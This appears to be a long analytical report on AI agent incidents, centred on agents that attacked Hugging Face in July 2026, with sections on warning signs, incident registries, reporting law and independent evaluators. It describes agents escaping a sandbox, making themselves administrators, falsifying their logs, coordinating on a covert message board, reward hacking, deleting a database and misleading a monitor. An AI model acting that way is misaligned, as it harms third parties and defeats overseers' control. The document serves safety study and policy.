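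The model's bias is less of a threat to the message count and the list of agents that used the board, which come largely from text searches that don't depend on the model's judgement. It most threatens the finding that agents hardly ever tried to deceive people, because that finding rests on the model having found few examples, and a model biased in the agents' favour would report few even if there were many. The investigators could have checked this by repeating the search with another company's model, or by hiding known examples of deception among the transcripts and counting how many the model reported.

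### OpenAI's terms

The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR had included all three in its list of what such an investigation should cover, published a day before it reached the agreement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. The investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, and the agreement did not cover training.

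There are a few clues about training. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted orders from strangers on the board. OpenAI removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. Forlini quotes the company's own report as saying that unintended communication between agents "rose sharply over the course of training". Such a rise would be expected if training rewarded communication, but it doesn't show which rewards were responsible, and no outsider has checked the claim.

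The agreed period also ended too early to cover what Dwarkesh considers the most concerning part. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. The main account of this is OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as the investigators' findings. In it, OpenAI also says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues think the usual filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside their remit.

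Critics online thought the investigation was much too small and narrow. Some objected that the agents were already using a message board on 26 June, before the main records begin, so the investigators could not see how the collaboration started. One argued that the investigators should have withdrawn when they realised this. Others denied that the work was independent at all. OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the text. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought, whereas the private version had more than 100. It could also decline to invite the investigators back, which gave them a reason not to offend it.

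Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They write that they knew they risked discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions and call the investigation "an excellent precedent". In their defence, OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate, and let them use its models at ten times the original rate. It also let them describe the terms of the agreement and say whether it had removed anything important without acknowledgement, and they say it had not.

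The arrangement was still weak by the standards of aviation. The NTSB keeps the companies involved out of its analysis, while OpenAI's comments led the investigators to change the emphasis and tone of their text as well as correct errors. Even so, the published findings were unflattering to the company. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) was disappointed by OpenAI's own report and astonished by the outside one. OpenAI's influence on the wording therefore seems less damaging than its control over the questions. The three investigators established in some detail what the agents did in one week of July, but they could not find out whether the company's next model would do it again.

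## Which early signs come before a hazardous result, and can they give warning?

Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, another American reactor had much the same failure without serious harm. On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut off part of the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor. A pressure relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open, so coolant escaped. The operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor had been running at only 9% of full power. On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor had been running near full power. A gauge seemed to show plenty of water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as those at Davis-Besse had done, and about half the core melted.

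Davis-Besse was a precursor, an earlier event that people could have noticed and that pointed to a higher chance of a later accident. President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island found that an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed both reactors, wrote to colleagues in February 1978 to warn that the same events at full power could have damaged the core. He asked them to tell operators not to cut back the emergency cooling too early. Another department asked whether this advice might cause different damage. Nobody had answered by the time of the accident, and the operators never received the warning.

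### How the nuclear industry scores a near miss

In 1978, an advisory committee recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study precursors systematically. The resulting Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the agency identifies accident precursors. Nuclear plants must report certain events, and a contractor's first screening removes about 85% of the reports. For events that survive further review, analysts adjust a risk model of the plant to match what happened. If something disrupted the plant, such as a loss of power, they calculate the conditional core damage probability, the chance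 that the event would have led to core damage. If equipment was out of order but nothing else happened, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event normally counts as a precursor if the calculated value is at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and as a significant one if it is at least one in a thousand (10⁻³).

These calculations assign a probability of 1 to whatever went wrong. Equipment that worked keeps its usual chance of failing, so good luck doesn't lower the plant's estimated risk.

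Suppose a plant loses its outside power while one of its two emergency generators is out for maintenance. The other generator starts, and nothing is damaged. The model might give a generator a 3% chance of failing to start, and the operators a 10% chance of failing to restore power in time without one. The conditional probability of core damage is then

1 × 1 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003.

The two 1s stand for the loss of power and the missing generator. The result, 3 × 10⁻³, makes this a significant precursor. With both generators available, and assuming they fail independently, the result would have been 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 9 × 10⁻⁵, so the missing generator made the event about 33 times as dangerous.

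The missing generator gets a score even if the outside power never fails. If the plant loses outside power on average three times a century, the chance of a loss in a given month is about 0.03/12 = 0.0025. A month without the generator therefore adds 0.0025 × (0.003 − 0.00009), or about 7 in a million. That counts as a precursor, although nobody at the plant would have seen anything happen.

These figures are invented, but the programme gave a score of 2 × 10⁻³ to a real event in 1996, when the Catawba 2 reactor lost outside power while an emergency generator was unavailable. The scores depend on the quality of the models. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Transmittal of Preliminary ASP Analysis of Palo Verde 2 Event*, a cover letter from the 1990s, warned that the basic models left out some safety equipment and procedures that plants had recently added, which could make an event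 look more dangerous than it was.

The highest-scoring event also isn't necessarily the most instructive. Reviewing past events, the programme found 16 significant precursors between the start of 1977 and the accident at Three Mile Island. The September 1977 event at Davis-Besse scored 10⁻³, the lowest score that counts as significant. Of the other 15 events, 11 scored higher, including one at Rancho Seco in California that scored 0.3. The score measures how close one plant came to damage, and is a poor guide to whether operators elsewhere would understand the same failure.

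The scores were more informative when added together. They total about 0.39, most of it from Rancho Seco, so a serious accident somewhere was a real possibility, even if nobody could have said where. According to the National Academy of Engineering, the programme's main purpose from the start was to estimate the risk from all plants together.

### Warnings that become normal

People can stop taking a warning seriously when they see it often and nothing bad follows. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed on a very cold morning. Engineers had been finding damage to these seals since 1981. They analysed damage that the design did not allow for, judged the risk acceptable and approved the next flight, and every safe return made that judgement easier to repeat. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called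 this the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, the engineers were mostly following the rules, so nobody saw the decisions as reckless.

Seven people died in 2003 when the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry, because foam had come off its fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The accident board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Foam loss was a poor predictor of an accident because it had preceded dozens of safe landings.

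### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had also given earlier signs. OpenAI's published timeline of these signs starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file of its own to the shared store of software packages.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent needed online files it could not reach, and tried to get to the internet through the package store | No response reported |
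| 12–13 May | One agent left a note asking others for a missing file; others found such notes and began to leave their own | No response reported |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in the store | Around this time, an internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access to the store | Responders found evidence of this on 5 July |
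| 27 June | Agents scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the store unavailable | Responders took it offline, blocked the flaw and removed the shared password |
| 7–8 July | Agents reached the internet again and built a new message board | Security tests had resumed on 7 July |

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, writes that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. One reason is that the alert on 27 June came from a test of hacking ability, where scanning a network is roughly what an agent should be doing. Information also failed to reach the people who most needed it, as with the memo at Babcock & Wilcox. An internal team had seen the message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting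 and handling incidents still did not know of it or understand its importance.

Another reason is that OpenAI had long used automatic monitors to read the chains of thought of its staff's coding agents, but used them less for research runs like these. A further reason is that it had no clear procedure for agents that misbehave in new ways, which may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. In July the responders handled the break-in as a security fault. They repaired the store and reported the flaw to its maker, which was right but not sufficient, because the agents found another way through within two days. The model behind most of the attack had been in training while the earlier message board existed.

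OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response. Its timeline makes them look clearer than they were, because it lists only events that led towards the attack and doesn't give the number of similar alerts that proved harmless. The decision on 27 June is therefore hard to judge. Restarting the tests on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then responders knew that agents had made themselves administrators and brought down a shared service.

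The case only partly fits Vaughan's idea. The advice on 27 June treated strange behaviour as normal for a security test, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe people gradually coming to accept it. Anthropic's treatment of the traits behind its own incidents is a closer parallel. Anthropic wrote in August that its published safety reports on earlier models had already described biased reasoning and recklessness. In one example, Claude Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. The traits were therefore known before July, but Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests did not show how severe they could become. It had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

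Anthropic also had a weak signal before it chose the final version of Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in its most serious incident. It had trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was legitimately blocked, and another without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. The difference in scores alone would have been a poor reason to reject the model, since chance could have produced it.

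### Collections of AI incidents

AI has no equivalent of the nuclear programme's scores, because nobody has a model of all the safeguards an agent would have to get past and how often each one fails. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* instead uses five warning levels and places the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2. The levels rank incidents by the behaviour people have documented, such as deception or taking resources without permission, and don't measure how likely worse behaviour is. Replay could provide an estimate in some cases. Investigators could restart agents many times from the state of 27 June, in a sealed copy of the network, and count how often they tried to attack an outside company.

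For now, researchers mostly collect cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR gathered them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026 after it studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each case has one score for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and another for deception. Twenty-five cases involve both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

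Most of METR's 44 cases are near misses or minor breaches, which makes the collection useful for studying early signs. But its contents depend heavily on who reported what. Twenty-one cases come from Anthropic's safety reports, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more. Another 18 come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting examples from more than 100 cases of cheating. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

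*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger collection of 487 records from public sources, up to September 2026. The records include attacks on agents, weaknesses that researchers reported and failures that no attacker provoked.

| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
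| Weakness reported to the developer | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 92 failures with no attacker are closest to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In one of the 92, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Only five of these failures caused no harm. Agents almost certainly have many more harmless failures, but few people publish them. The nuclear programme can study near misses because plants have to report them, whereas the registry mostly receives reports of agent failures after someone has lost something.

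Kumar and colleagues warn that their figures can't show how often agents fail. The registry doesn't count agents that ran without trouble. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved real harm, but the share rises to 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records. Fully autonomous systems caused harm in 54% of their records and simple assistants in 8%. Autonomy may not explain the whole difference, because the records for autonomous systems also contain more field incidents and fewer laboratory demonstrations.

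### Patterns that recur

Several conditions appear in more than one company's accounts. The most common is a task that the agent can't complete as intended. In May, OpenAI's agents turned to the package store when they could not get files they needed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found that its target had become unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise. It tried to stop seven more times later in the run, which also included break-ins to real systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in its wider evidence, with agents facing hard tasks routinely deceiving or overreaching to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no serious attempt by agents to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

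ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Based on OpenAI's figures, an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to come up on the message board as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. Unsolved tasks and longer reasoning probably reinforce each other, since an agent that solves its task quickly has no reason to keep looking around.

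Reward hacking is another recurring pattern. In one OpenAI training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing it. The agent reached the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI's later review found that both this kind of cheating and probing of the surrounding computer systems became more common over the training runs behind the attack.

Anthropic's experiment with a model deliberately trained to reward hack supports this link. After training on 80 flawed tasks, the model attacked in 38% of runs of the simulated Hugging Face scenario, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. This is better evidence than a collection of incidents because the researchers introduced the suspected cause themselves and had other models for comparison. But the training contained far more flawed tasks than normal training should, so the experiment can't show how much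 ordinary reward hacking raises the risk.

Developers have sometimes acted on such a sign. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic took this as a sign of reward hacking, discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. Nobody can say whether this prevented an incident, because people who act on a warning often can't tell what would have happened otherwise.

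### How many alarms would be real

A sign that often precedes a hazardous result can still be a poor warning. Suppose 1 run in 100,000 turns hazardous, and a certain sign appears in 90% of those runs and 1% of all others. Ten million runs would divide as follows:

| | Sign appears | Sign doesn't appear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run turns hazardous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Run stays harmless | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
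| Total | 100,089 | 9,899,911 | 10,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 100,089 alarms are real, or about 1 in 1,100. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hazardous run once the sign has appeared:

(0.9 × 0.00001) / (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0009.

A run that shows the sign is about 90 times as likely as the average run to produce a hazardous result, but most alarms are still false because harmless runs are so much more common. For half of the alarms to be real, the sign could appear in only about 9 of every million harmless runs.

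Anthropic's search of its own records had an even lower yield. Its first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which contained only the four known incidents, or one per 2.3 million flags. Anthropic deliberately made the scan broad because missing an incident would have been worse than reviewing too many transcripts. This was practical because a model did the reviewing.

A second check can help a great deal if it fails for different reasons. Suppose the example had a second, independent sign with the same error rates. If an alarm required both signs, about 1 alarm in 13 would be real, but the pair would catch only 81 of the 100 hazardous runs. However, checks on the same agent are often not independent. The monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning misled flagged only about 1% of the actions in that incident, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. In another incident, the monitor flagged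 nothing without the reasoning, so a company would need to run the monitor both with and without it.

People also stop trusting alarms that are nearly always false. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use for longer. To counter this, OpenAI now requires teams responding to its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the uncertainty of 27 June would have been a reason to stop if the alert had counted as severe. The rule also causes many unnecessary pauses, which may be acceptable for a test run but would be harder to accept for a service with paying customers.

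OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate covers only the attack. Outsiders would also need to know how many alarms the monitor raises in an ordinary week to judge whether staff would have taken this one seriously.

### What uneventful runs would add

Investigators can use a collection of incidents to estimate how often a sign appears in hazardous runs, but they need records of harmless runs to tell how often it appears there too. Researchers who study only known failures may therefore mistake a common habit for a warning. They can also miss a real warning, as engineers did on the night before the Challenger launch. The engineers looked at the temperatures of earlier flights with damaged seals and saw no clear pattern, because damage had occurred on both warm and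 cool days. The presidential commission later added the flights without damage, which revealed the link with cold. Seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

Anthropic has made a comparison of this kind for biased reasoning, using a classifier to find mild cases in training, such as a model arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules. Late in training, these appeared in 2.0% of episodes for Mythos 5 and 2.5% for Mythos 5.1, even though Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions much less often in later simulations. A more specific sign was little more useful. In 0.14% of late training episodes on certain computer tasks, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that they were simulated, compared with 0.21% for the better-behaved Opus 5. The mix of training tasks differed between models, so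 these figures aren't conclusive, but neither sign would have singled out Mythos 5 at that stage. Without the comparison, both could easily have been taken for obvious precursors of the July incidents.

METR wants outside investigators to have access to training data, which would let them make such comparisons too. The Decoder reports that this access would include running classifiers to count how often similar behaviour occurred. An investigator could also define the sign in advance, then have reviewers who don't know how each run ended look for it in the hazardous runs and in a large random sample of uneventful runs on the same tasks.

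The false-alarm rate would be easier to measure than the miss rate, because harmless runs are plentiful and hazardous ones are scarce. A classifier could check the roughly 330,000 harmless runs needed to show that a sign appears in fewer than 9 in a million of them. But if a sign appeared in all four of Anthropic's incidents, the 95% interval for how often it appears in such incidents would still run from about 40% to 100%, and that range assumes future incidents will resemble these four.

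By Greenblatt's figures, about 58% of the agents that used the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents were reading the same messages and copying one another, so for most purposes they amount to a single case. Using a message board would be an excellent warning sign if the cases were independent, but since they weren't, a company that found a board among its own agents could not conclude that an attack was more likely than not.

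A precursor can be worth removing even if it doesn't give a useful warning. Most agents given impossible tasks never attack anyone, so stopping every agent that meets one would achieve little. But checking beforehand that a task can be solved takes little effort, and Anthropic now asks outside testers to do this before they run its unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

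## Who should investigate, and how can the findings be shared safely?

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let outsiders investigate, though no law required it to, and decided which questions they could ask. California and the European Union have rules on reporting AI incidents, but a developer can comply with them without showing the evidence to an independent investigator.

### What the law requires

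California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025 and was the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* gives the maximum civil penalty for a violation as $1 million. The law recognises four kinds of critical incident:

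- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

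At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the first two kinds, and nothing suggests damage on the scale of the third. The fourth is more arguable, because the agents falsified parts of their own logs and made themselves administrators of an OpenAI system, and the test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of the developer. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. Whether that showed a higher risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement, and the developer makes that judgement first, when it decides whether to report.

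The law also didn't cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed later. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes the attack would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required yearly outside audits, though nobody can know whether an auditor would have noticed the agents' message board. California's Attorney General has since announced his own investigation, but his office enforces the law, and aviation keeps enforcement separate from safety investigation.

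The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm. Signatories are also expected to provide a root cause analysis describing the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed.

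OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the attack. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The developer therefore analyses its own failure, much as hospitals do, and its competitors may never learn what it found.

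The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill on independent evaluation and reporting that members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

### Seven proposals for better rules

In his brief of 18 September 2026, Kara argues that the public learned of the year's incidents only because companies, victims, researchers and government testers chose to speak about them. The table lists his seven recommendations alongside problems that came to light in 2026.

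| Recommendation | Problem |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | California's law mostly applies only after someone is hurt |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | An unreleased model did most of the attack on Hugging Face |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could examine |
| Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something | OpenAI took about a week to learn that the agents were its own |
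| Specify what data developers must preserve | Many transcripts had gaps, and nobody could rerun the main model |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | A frank report can become evidence against the company that wrote it |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and spread the lessons | OpenAI repaired one flaw in July, and its agents found another within two days |

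The rule on preserving data may matter most for tracing a hazardous discovery, because no legal power can recover what a company has deleted. Today's collections of AI incidents contain few harmless failures, and the rule on near misses would start to fill that gap. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems from other safety-critical industries, also counts near misses as incidents.

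### Should investigation be compulsory?

The idea of an official investigator is older than the events of 2026. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended an independent agency to look for the root cause of each significant AI incident. The main argument for making investigations compulsory is that a company with something to hide won't invite investigators in.

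However, compulsion could make people less candid. Engineers may say as little as possible if their words could be used in a lawsuit. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and punishing those that misreport deliberately or negligently. Broad protection would be unfair to victims, since a company could report an incident to avoid paying for it. Narrower protection could cover what people tell investigators but still let courts obtain the logs.

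Developers also worry about exposing their secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. An investigator can read such material without publishing it, but attackers could still steal it from the investigator. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its servers in May, trying to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. It divides its information into six levels of confidentiality. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, which they discuss by codename. A government agency that investigated every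 developer would hold more secrets than METR does and would need at least as much protection.

The cost seems manageable if the law covers only serious cases. The Hugging Face inquiry used about $400,000 worth of computing, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. It is less clear who should pay. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. However, an evaluator that relies on a developer's money is in a weak position to criticise that developer. METR avoids such payments and raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources in six months. Skilled people may be harder to find than money, since many who understand these systems best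 work for the companies that build them.

Speed is a more serious problem. The NTSB took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash, and in that time an AI developer would have replaced a model several times. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack reported within two months, but they could check only a small part of what their AI assistants wrote. An agency could publish the basic facts within weeks and the causes later, as air crash investigators do.

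Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of that attack, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people are talking about auditing before there is anything settled to audit. Companies rarely make claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no agreed method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An official investigator would face the same problem and might give weak methods undeserved authority. This is a better argument against writing specific methods into law than against a power to demand evidence, because researchers need evidence from real incidents to improve their methods.

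### What developers have granted so far

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised them "employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

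OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each assessor's terms in detail. METR's terms with Anthropic changed between its short review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

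| Assessment | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment risks, published 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it |
| METR's study of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published 5 November | Eleven weeks at the company, about 15 interviews, internal data | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether its findings depended on it |
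| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, saved checkpoints and training data | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their full chains of thought and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

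The ban on publishing results about internal models would severely limit an incident investigation. Under Transluce's terms, most of what investigators learned about the attack on Hugging Face would have stayed secret, because the main model was unreleased. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes to it, but the committee is part of the organisation under review.

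Interviews are another weak point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's rule that it can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but organisational causes, such as a warning that nobody passed on, are often known only from people's memories. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen access over time. Transluce says its own access is not "employee-like".

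OpenAI can also delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants developers to have time to fix a problem before assessors reveal it. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that outsiders could exploit, but much less so for a finding about the company's own conduct.

Some of the new access could still help investigators trace causes. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including its checkpoints and monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within the agreed scope. The Hugging Face investigators had agreed not to look at training. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught that attack, because it arose much earlier in development.

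METR's findings on Anthropic suggest that a company's right to redact a report need not prevent conclusions that are awkward for it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but said that the models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR's longer study, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. None of these publications is an investigation of an incident, so nobody has yet tested Anthropic's terms on one.

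### When the explanation is also a recipe

A complete account of a hazardous discovery, unlike an air crash report, might let a reader repeat what it describes, because the steps that explain the result are often the steps needed to reach it.

Software researchers handle a similar problem with coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and sets a deadline, often 90 days. The maker releases a fix, and the finder then publishes the details. Without a deadline, the maker could leave the flaw unfixed indefinitely. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* adapts this practice to AI. Transluce generally tells the developer first and goes public within 60 days, unless both agree to wait longer while the developer works on a fix. It decides case by case how to handle behaviour such as deception, which may have no specific fix. It may withhold details that would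 mainly help attackers, especially for models with public weights, which can't be withdrawn once released.

HAWK was an easy case for coordinated disclosure because nobody was using the scheme yet. The invented case of the document converter is harder. Once the company has repaired the flaw and most customers have updated, publishing it does little damage. But the transcript also shows how to get an agent to find such flaws, and updating the converter can't remove that danger.

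A toxin can't be repaired. "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery," the 2022 paper on toxic molecules, left out the details. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues found a better compromise in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Wittmann's team used AI design tools to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and found that the screening software missed many of them. Before publishing, they worked confidentially with the software's makers to improve it. The improved software caught an average of about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

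The article reports these results, but the sensitive data and code are available only through IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit. The researchers sorted the material into tiers by how dangerous it could be. Applicants have to say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and biosecurity experts review each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The arrangement also allows IBBIS to release material when it is no longer dangerous, and provides for a successor if IBBIS closes.

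The same approach could work for an agent's transcript. The public could read the timeline, the organisational causes and the recommendations. Vetted researchers could read the transcript without its most dangerous steps, and a few investigators could replay the whole run on a sealed computer. This puts a lot of trust in whoever decides who gets access, and they might turn away a competent critic. It would also still reveal that the discovery is possible, which may be the most useful fact for someone trying to repeat it.

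### What redaction costs other investigators

Redaction does the most damage when the evidence is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. A reader who can't see the evidence has to accept METR's interpretation or ignore it. Trusting METR would be much easier if the hidden evidence were a simple measurement.

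The reason for a redaction also matters. Anthropic said it was mainly removing information that could speed up other developers. That may be a legitimate concern, but it is different from withholding instructions for making a weapon, and it coincides with the company's commercial interest. Investigators could label each redaction with its reason, so readers know whether it was made for safety or for competitive advantage. An outsider who has read the full text can also judge whether the redactions are fair. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it read the unredacted version, and its assessment included the scope of the redactions and the reasons Anthropic gave for them.

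Some evidence is safe to publish even when the transcript isn't. In the invented case, the replay counts with and without the crash would support the causal claim but wouldn't explain how to write the dangerous document. Investigators could also publish the sealed transcript's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone who gained access to the transcript later could use the code to confirm that it hadn't been changed.

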